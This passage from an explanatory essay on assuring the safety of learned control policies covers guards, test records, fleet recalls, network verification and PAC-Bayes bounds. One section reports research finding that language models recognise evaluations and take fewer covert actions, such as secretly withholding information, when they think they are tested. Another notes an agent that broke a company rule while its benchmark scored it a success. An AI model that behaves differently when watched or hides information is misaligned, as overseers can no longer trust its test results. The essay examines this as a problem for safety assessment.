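A guard can also raise a false alarm and act when there is no danger. A missed hazard causes harm only if the policy fails too, so a reliable policy reduces the risk from missed hazards, but it doesn't protect against false alarms, which the guard can cause by itself. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a 0.1% doubt about the guard is low enough to reduce the risk from missed hazards considerably. If false alarms are dangerous, that doubt may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests also show that false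 alarms are rare. A guard that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would make an emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving.

A monitor can raise false alarms even when its software is correct, if its specification is wrong. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitoring system was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, so a proof that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

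Avoiding every collision can also make a system very slow. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m in front of the car in the earlier example, braking can only slow the car to about 12 m/s before it hits them. To guarantee stopping in time, a guard would have to limit the car to 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) wherever someone might be hidden 15 m ahead.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2026) compares a shield with a method that repairs the controller's safety certificate when an obstacle appears. In one test, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs. The runs took six times as long to compute as with the repair method, the average reward was 6% lower, and the success rate fell from 100% to 97%. In several other tests, the reward fell by less than 1%, so how much a shield hurts performance depends heavily on the task. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks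 with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a drone that stopped moving when researchers added a filter to a policy trained without one. In another example, a filter allowed a drone that would have hit a wall to complete its route.

Engineers can design the guard to become stricter only in unfamiliar conditions. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) adjusts a filter according to the policy's confidence. In preliminary tests, small race cars using this filter were as fast as with the most permissive fixed filter in conditions the filter was designed for, and as safe as with the most cautious one elsewhere. But the guard's strictness depends on a confidence score for the learned policy, so an assessor would also need evidence that the score is reliable, which removes some of the advantage of a separate guard.

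### Hazards without a safe fallback

A simple guard may not cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which engineers can build without machine learning. In tests by the American Automobile Association, it was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections. A federal study lists 37 categories of accidents involving human drivers, and driverless cars may add others.

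Stopping can be dangerous. Even a car that has stopped safely can block a fire engine, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if a monitor shuts down a faulty system, another system or a pilot has to take over its work. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018) that aviation safety currently relies on automation handing control to a human when something goes wrong. They list "never give up" among the challenges for aircraft with fewer pilots, where automation would have to deal with such emergencies itself.

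Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers of protection so that the crude fallback is rarely needed. Nuclear plants, for example, have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as a last resort. Suppose a car's policy mistakes an object on the road for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency guard that detects only an obstruction would brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate guard with better perception could change lanes earlier. The intermediate guard might use machine learning, and its mistakes would matter less because the emergency guard would remain. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest switching between simple guards designed for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways.

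### Results with guarded learned policies

Recent experiments show that guards can prevent many failures, though far from all. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on robot policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) added a guard to a driving policy without retraining it:

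| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Robot episodes with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Robot tasks completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Robot tasks completed safely | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Driving routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Driving routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |

The robot shield did not significantly change how many tasks the robots completed, so the extra safety seems to have had little effect on performance. On unfamiliar routes, the driving guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. A benchmark score that increases with distance travelled rose by only 0.6%. That score doesn't reflect most of the guard's benefit, because a car that crashes late in a route can outscore one that stops and waits.

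The guarded robots still collided about 42% as often as the unguarded ones, and the guarded cars hit pedestrians about 48% as often. If any guard could have prevented some of the remaining collisions, these guards are certainly imperfect, so $p_B$, the probability that a guard is imperfect, is 1. An assessor using Littlewood and Rushby's formula could then give the guard no credit. The assessor would have to test the guarded system as a whole, and a clean record would prove no more than it would for an unguarded policy.

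A guard can also help to improve the policy. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained driving policies with a filter in place and penalised them whenever it intervened. Without the filter, the retrained policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.89 for the original policies. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%. The improved policy alone would still crash about once every 25 kilometres. As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* explains, a guarantee for filtered actions does not carry over to the policy without the filter, so a filter used in training has to stay on in service.

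## Does the test record represent future service?

All of these approaches use a test record, even those that rely mainly on a prior or a guard. The record predicts performance in service only if the operational profile and the system stay the same, the episodes are independent, and testers recognise every failure. Each of these four assumptions has proved false in real systems, and in one case 28 people died as a result.

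### When the operational profile changes

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement, used software from Ariane 4, where it had a good record. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 4 never exceeded that limit while the routine was running. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the conversion failed, and both the main unit and its identical backup shut down. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory.

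The routine would have failed at high horizontal velocity on either rocket, so $f(s)$ for that situation was 1 on both. The situation's share of flights, $q(s)$, was 0 on Ariane 4 and 1 on Ariane 5, so the probability of this failure rose from 0 to 1 without any change to the routine.

Running time can also be part of the profile. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second, and a computer can't store one tenth exactly in binary. The resulting error grew to about a third of a second after 100 hours, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that the battery had been running for over 100 hours, whereas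 the Army had expected Patriots to run for only a few hours at a time. Daniels and Tudor point out that short runs can't reveal faults that develop slowly, as this one did.

A moderate mismatch does limited harm. If no situation is more than $k$ times as common in service as it was in testing, then

$$\sum_s q_{\text{service}}(s)\,f(s)\;\le\;k\sum_s q_{\text{test}}(s)\,f(s).$$

With $k=3$, the policy that passed 1,000 episodes has an upper bound of 0.9% instead of 0.3%. Situations that never came up in testing are a bigger problem, because no value of $k$ covers them. If they make up 1% of service, the policy might fail in all of them. The bound is then about 1.3% if the rest of service matches testing, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

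Waymo's freeway service ran into this problem in 2026. The company had expanded freeway driving only the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, lists one construction-zone event on 11 April, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars could enter a construction zone at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the zone.

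Waymo paused its freeway service in May. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company as saying its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they made at least 380,000 passages in the 38 days from the first event to the last, and 13 errors would be about one in 29,000. But the company's figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets. If one passage in a hundred was on a freeway, the error rate there was about one in 290.

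The pause removed freeways from the cars' operational profile. Removing a situation this way is often quicker than repairing the policy, but it works less well when the operator can't control whether the situation arises. In April, after a car drove into a flooded section of road, Waymo also stopped operating its cars in some conditions where floods were likely on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect, in which a car on one of these roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In May several Waymo cars still met floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service there too.

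### When the system changes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

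The release reached all 3,067 driverless cars. Waymo knows of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. Waymo had driven 127 million rider-only miles by September 2025, but mostly with earlier versions, in which the feature did not cause this behaviour. Those miles could not have shown how the old feature would work with the new predictions.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by America's accident investigators, reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. This failure had a different immediate cause. A test of the driving software alone would have missed it because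 the remote assistant is also part of the system.

For a language-model agent, the system includes still more parts. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, counts the model, its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of them may change how the agent behaves.

Engineers who edit a hand-written program can list the lines they changed and argue that the rest will work as before, but they have no such list after retraining a learned policy. If they followed Littlewood's rule of counting only failure-free running since the last change, they would have to discard the whole record at every update. Fleet operators instead pool the records of all versions, which assumes that updates never make anything worse. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that any software update or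 new operating area can weaken predictions from past data.

Strigini and his colleagues have looked for an approach between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure rates, one before a change and one after it, and the assessor states a belief about how the two are related. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, develop the case where engineers intended the change as an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies the same approach to a change of season in the same city.

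In a simplified example of how much evidence carries over from one version to the next, an assessor considers 100 equally likely cases. In 50, neither version has a dangerous fault. In 40, both versions fail in 0.3% of episodes. In the other 10, the old version has no dangerous fault, but the update introduces one that makes the new version fail in 0.3% of episodes. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old.

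| Evidence | Confidence that the new version is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1,000 clean episodes with the old version | 81% |
| Any number of clean episodes with the old version | at most 83% |
| 1,000 clean episodes with the new version | 95% |
| 1,000 clean episodes with each version | 99% |

The old version's record can rule out the 40 cases in which both versions are bad, but not the 10 in which the update introduced the problem. After 1,000 clean episodes with the old version, the probability of those 10 cases rises from 10% to 16%. Only testing the new version can remove the doubt about the update, but the old version's record is still useful because it raises the final figure from 95% to 99%.

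The 90% needs a basis, such as a review of the change or a rerun of old scenarios. An assessor also needs records that identify the software version. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo which version was running at each school-bus incident and how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. An analyst could combine such data with the release dates to estimate each version's failure rate per encounter, which can't be calculated from total mileage.

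### When episodes are not independent

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe possible dependence between tests with two numbers. One is the overall probability of failure, $x$. The other, $\lambda$, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda=x$, the episodes are independent, and if $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster. The probability of $n$ clean episodes is

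$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A policy that fails in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent episodes without a failure. If $\lambda=0.9$, its failures come in runs of ten on average, with long failure-free stretches between them, and that chance rises to 74%. The 1,000 episodes provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 2.9%. At $\lambda=1$, every episode repeats the result of the first, so a record of any length provides no more evidence than one episode.

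An assessor rarely knows $\lambda$. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* examines the case where the assessor accepts only that the tests may be correlated. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails in no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails in no more than one in 10,000. The table gives the worst-case confidence in the second bound after failure-free tests, if the assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults.

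| Clean tests | Certainly independent | 5% doubt about independence | 5% doubt, possibly fault-free system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 94% |

In the third column, confidence rises and then collapses, although the system never fails. Under the worst prior, a good system has a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000, so it would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. If the results were perfectly correlated, a system that passed the first test would pass them all. A longer run without failures therefore makes it look more likely that the tests could not produce one, perhaps because they were all easy or the test oracle was broken.

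Confidence collapses partly because the assessor has claimed so little. Most people who saw a million clean tests would suspect the failure rate was well below one in 100,000, and an assessor who could justify some belief in a lower rate would avoid the largest loss of confidence. Assessors of simple protection systems can argue that there may be no faults at all, which keeps confidence from falling. Salako and Zhao don't think anyone can expect software that drives a car to be free of faults.

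A few early failures can help by showing that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated, since perfect correlation would produce only passes or only failures. A long clean run after the failures then counts in the system's favour, and confidence can eventually approach certainty. However, each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor's suspicion of positive correlation is at least as strong as the prior confidence in the system, a few isolated failures permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. Testers can get some of the same reassurance with less effort by running a deliberately faulty policy through the tests and checking that it fails.

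Correlation also arises in a fleet because thousands of cars run the same software. Waymo's 13 freeway events fell on three dates. If the events had been independent, with the same average rate over the 38 days, a day with seven or more would be expected less than once in ten million days. Several cars probably met the same road works and made the same mistake.

### When failures go unrecognised

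The school-bus fault caused no crashes, so a crash count would have missed it. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and later cases resulted in citations. The regulator opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident. A policy can therefore have no crashes on record while repeatedly doing something dangerous that has not yet hurt anyone, whether through luck or because other people take care.

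Benchmarks for language-model agents often check only the final outcome. Huang applied additional checks to 456 recorded runs in which agents handled telecom customers' problems. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 runs as failures. A check of the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but Huang warns that the lack of flags on the other 49 runs is not evidence that they complied, since the checks may have missed failures.

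A log can also record every failure but omit important details. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They ask what an assessor can conclude from a log that records failures but not their type.

If a log doesn't record the type of each failure, the omission makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. Suppose a good monitor fails once in a million decisions, and only by raising false alarms, while a bad one fails once in 1,000 decisions and both raises false alarms and misses hazards. If an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor is good and then sees one failure of unknown type, that confidence drops to 0.9%. About 7,700 further clean decisions bring it up to 95%. But if the failure was a missed hazard,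 the monitor can't be the good one, and no number of clean decisions should restore confidence.

In Salako and Muhammad's scenario, a monitor fails once after about $9\times10^{11}$ clean decisions. An assessor who knows which of the two types of error occurred, and can show that neither type is practically impossible, needs around $10^{13}$ more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the types would stop after about a thousandth of that number. If the evidence doesn't rule out a good monitor that never makes one of the two types of error, no finite number of clean decisions is enough.

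This happens even though the assessor uses the least favourable prior throughout, because the method's guarantee covers only the evidence used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the worst result. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor would run it three times, for two false alarms, two missed hazards, and one of each.

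### When the policy recognises the test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reports that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. It also presents evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

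Suppose a policy recognises a share $r$ of its test episodes as tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes service for a test. Then only $n(1-r)$ of the $n$ test episodes are evidence about service. If $r$ is 20.6%, 1,000 clean episodes count as only 794, and the upper bound rises from 0.30% to 0.38%, which is a minor correction. If $r$ is 99%, they count as only ten, and the bound is 26%.

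How often a model writes that it might be in a test doesn't show whether its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in service. It can recognise a test without writing so, or mention the possibility without changing what it does. Models may also recognise tests of rare, serious misbehaviour most often, because those scenarios are the hardest to make realistic. Running more of these tests wouldn't help, since every new one could contain the same clues.

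### What service data can repair

Judging a policy by its record in service, which the fleet advocates argue is the most realistic test, avoids much of this problem. In ordinary service there is also no test for the policy to recognise. Developers of language models can likewise study how a model handles real users' requests.

For a self-driving car, service data come only from the roads where the company chose to operate and the versions it was running at the time. Using them to predict safety in the next city or the next release requires an argument that the change does no harm. Service data also don't solve the problem of unrecognised failures, which may be harder to find in service than in testing. A tester can arrange to know the right answer to every test question, but nobody checks most of the answers that a language model gives its users.

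The staged deployment that Bishop and colleagues propose for new vehicles could also limit the damage from a bad update, if a company first installed each release on a small part of its fleet. Such a small trial would still miss many faults. The school-bus release led to at least 13 known events in about eight weeks across 3,067 cars. If the company had limited it to 100 cars for those eight weeks, the expected number of events would have been about 0.4, with about a 65% chance of no events.

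## Can anyone have prior confidence in a learned policy?

Even before a small first release, the assessor needs a reason to expect that the policy is safe. Strigini and his colleagues include this expectation in the calculation as prior confidence, for example 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. The assessor has to base this figure on something other than passed test episodes to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

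Prior confidence in conventional software rests on understanding it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers list the hazards and write requirements that remove or reduce them. The engineers then show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any extra code, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm. They can give a reason for each step, which others can check.

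A learned policy usually has requirements but no specification that explains why its weights have the values they do. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the behaviour looks right, and developers can only hope that a system which handles its training examples will also handle similar cases. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby think such systems may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference.

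Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the trustworthiness perspective. Its supporters hold that developers can analyse, test and restrict a learned component until it deserves confidence without relying on a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby disagree mainly when the targets are demanding. Where failures don't threaten lives and modest confidence is enough, they think careful selection of training data might support a prior, which testing could then strengthen.

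### Proofs about neural networks

Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence for the trustworthiness perspective. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can try to prove that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region, which contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

The leading verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two hidden neurons, which compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The output is their sum, and engineers need it to stay below 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier's first upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier then splits the region at $x=0$. In each half one neuron is always 0, so the sum is at most 1, which completes the proof. In the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every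 additional neuron, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, which give 186 checks. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

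The best tool on each of five benchmarks in the competition had these results:

| What the verifier had to prove | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu gives acceptable turn advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| A system that starts in a region marked safe stays there | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
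| A network still recognises a traffic sign after small pixel changes | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| The image classifier VGG-16 gives the same answer after pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so size alone doesn't prevent a proof. But the proofs for VGG-16 are much narrower. An ACAS Xu property can cover a whole class of encounters between aircraft, whereas each VGG-16 check covers only limited changes to the pixels of one photograph. Another benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

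The traffic-sign result shows that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of such properties. Two of the three networks recognised over 95% of German signs in normal tests. No tool could prove that the property held in any of the 45 checks, and the best tool found altered images that violated it in 36.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. One such classifier correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the two figures are 57% and 35%. These percentages come from 10,000 test images, so applying them to new images requires the same inductive step as with any other test record.

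The two control benchmarks are closest to what an assessor of a learned policy needs, because they include a model of how the system moves, so a proof covers everything that happens after the start instead of a single output. But the systems have at most six state variables, and the quadrotor benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the real flight dynamics. The proof applies to a real quadrotor only if that approximation is good enough.

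### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Suppose an assessor considers 100 equally likely policies. Of these, 50 have no dangerous faults, 20 violate a written property, and 30 have only faults that no written property describes. A proof eliminates the 20 and leaves 80. Although the proof is certain, the assessor's confidence that the policy has no dangerous faults rises only from 50% to 62.5% (50 out of 80).

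For a policy that acts on camera images, much of the specification is likely to be unwritten. Engineers can define "the answer does not change when the pixels change slightly", but they have no formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image". Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the property people care about is accurate perception, which a stable network can still lack.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A proof that each image classifier tolerated small pixel changes would not have addressed this fault, which was in how the system combined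 sensor data over time.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that finished fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, produced 1,947 proofs with no known error. If the competition exposed every error, the rule of three would limit Vibecheck's rate of false proofs to about 0.15%. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and they learn of most false proofs only when another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check. For a real policy, properties that nobody wrote down are a much larger source of doubt than verifier errors.

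### Bounds on performance in new environments

Some researchers derive a bound on how often a trained policy will fail in new environments, instead of writing detailed properties. They usually use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before training, the developers choose a reference distribution over possible policies. Training produces a second distribution, from which they draw the policy they use. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions, because a greater distance means a greater risk that the policy has merely adapted to its training environments.

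If the policies never fail in $N$ training environments, a common form of the bound on their average failure probability is

$$p\le\frac{K+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $K$ measures the distance and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Despite the name, the reference distribution doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs, so the result is a confidence bound, like the rule of three.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the theory to robots that use depth cameras:

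| Task | Training set | Guaranteed success rate | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 1,000 environments | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 simulated environments | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 29.4% |

The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That fits the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to check it closely, since two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure probability as high as 28%.

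These were early results, and better training could reduce the bounds, but the formula limits how far they can fall. Even if training changed nothing, so that $K=0$, 1,000 environments without a failure would give a bound of 0.7% at 95% confidence, while a separate test of the same size would give 0.3%. A bound of one in a million would require about 12 million environments, compared with 3 million for a separate test.

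With PAC-Bayes, developers can use the training episodes themselves as evidence and don't have to collect a test set. But the method uses the same kind of exposure as testing, and less efficiently, so it can't supply the confidence that testing lacks. It also needs the same assumption about the operational profile as testing does. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes future data as coming from the same process as the training data. Majumdar and colleagues offer an extension for environments from a different distribution.

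Policies trained by trial and error raise a further difficulty, because each step in a training run depends on the steps before it. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that accounts for this dependence using the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. Some earlier bounds were so loose for long tasks that they ruled nothing out, but the new bound is informative for several simulated control tasks.

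However, the guarantee covers the policy's average reward, not its probability of a dangerous failure. If a safe run earns 1 and a dangerous one earns 0, a guaranteed average of 0.95 still allows one dangerous run in 20. If the reward also depends on speed or comfort, an assessor may be unable to work out a useful limit on dangerous runs.

### Evidence of a careful process

Aviation regulators accept a disciplined development process as part of the evidence for conventional software, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a comparable process for learned components. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and an argument for the assurance case. If a requirement does not hold, they go back to an earlier stage.

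*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process to policies that learn by trial and error. Such a policy has no fixed training set to inspect, so the developers document how they will train and test it. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see.

The paper demonstrates the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The developers tested it in 1,000 random runs. The independent team used 500 random runs and 250 that started close to an obstacle:

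| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Independent test | Starts near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No run over 20 steps | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Separating the teams was useful because the independent team found a situation in which the vehicle missed two of its three requirements, although it had passed both random tests. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise the developers to revise their plans.

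But the passes don't show that the vehicle met its requirements. It succeeded in 60.2% of 1,000 runs, but its true success rate could still be just under 58%, below the required 60%. It averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, but some runs could have exceeded the limit of 20. A team can therefore complete a stage, record the evidence and still accept a policy that misses its requirements.

Completing the stages is evidence of care, and it may well make dangerous faults less likely. But an assessor has no data with which to turn that into a figure such as 90%, because the example exists only in simulation and has no service record. Littlewood and Strigini objected to the aviation standard because nobody had shown how following it affected failure rates. Their objection applies even more strongly here, since airliner software at least has decades of service behind it.

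### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research addresses Bloomfield and Rushby's objection most directly. Researchers in this field try to find out what the parts of a trained network represent and how they produce its behaviour. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that researchers had linked learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but judged this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

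Assurance is difficult because it requires a claim about all circumstances. Suppose researchers find a group of neurons that becomes active when a pedestrian appears in the images they examine. To rely on this finding, an assessor would also have to know that the group becomes active for every pedestrian and that the car then brakes. Establishing this takes either a proof or another sample of cases, and both have limits.

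Interpretability can still provide evidence about particular faults. If an assessor is 80% confident that a policy is sound, and inspecting the network would reveal half of all dangerous faults, a clean inspection raises that confidence to 89%. If the inspection would reveal only a tenth of them, confidence rises to 82%. Researchers could estimate the share of faults that inspections reveal by deliberately training faults into networks and counting how many the inspectors find. Without such a measurement, the assessor can't calculate how much a clean inspection should raise their confidence. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the measured share would be too high.

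Another approach is to have the system output an explanation for each decision. A loan program might report that it would have approved an application if the income had been $5,000 higher, and a checker could reject decisions whose explanations break the lender's rules. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated. This method checks decisions one at a time during operation, so it is more like a guard than prior evidence about the whole learned policy.

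### What a justified figure would require

A numerical prior could come from the record of earlier policies built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken record extends to records with failures. If $s$ of $n$ earlier policies met their goal, and the assessor had no previous opinion of the method, the probability that the next one meets its goal is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

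Eight successes out of eight give 90%, but nine out of ten give only 83%.

To count an earlier policy as a success, the assessor needs evidence that it met the goal. Zhao and colleagues' rig-inspection vehicle has a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, which takes about 30,000 failure-free miles to show for one vehicle, or 240,000 for eight. The resulting 90% prior then reduces the next vehicle's test from 3,000 miles to about 830. Collecting this evidence requires almost no extra driving if the earlier vehicles covered the distance in ordinary service. Otherwise, the developers would have to drive the 240,000 miles specially, and would need to build over 110 more vehicles in the same way before the shorter tests saved as many miles.

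The same approach fails for the most demanding goals. Showing that one earlier driving policy was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death, and a 90% prior would require eight earlier policies, each shown to be that safe.

The earlier policies must also be separate trials of the method. Writing 20 versions of a program by hand would be impractical, but a developer can train 20 policies from different random starting points and test them all in a simulator. The tests show how much the results depend on chance in training. However, the policies share their training data, so if the data leave out an important situation, all 20 may mishandle it.

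The ACAS Xu networks seem to show this pattern. In the competition's list of results, the first 45 checks all ended in a proof, while 36 of the next 42 ended in a counterexample. Each of the first four properties has 45 checks, one per network, so every network apparently satisfied one property and most violated another. Counting the 45 proofs as independent successes would greatly overstate the evidence for the method.

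A fleet operator that updates its software often may have the most useful record, because each release is a new product of the same process. Suppose three of a company's 50 releases turned out to have introduced a dangerous fault. The formula gives $48/52$, or 92% confidence that the next release will not introduce one. An assessor could use this figure when deciding how much of the old version's driving record to carry over to the new one. If three more of the 50 releases introduced dangerous faults that nobody has noticed, the figure should be 87%.

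## Is the guard independent of the policy it guards?

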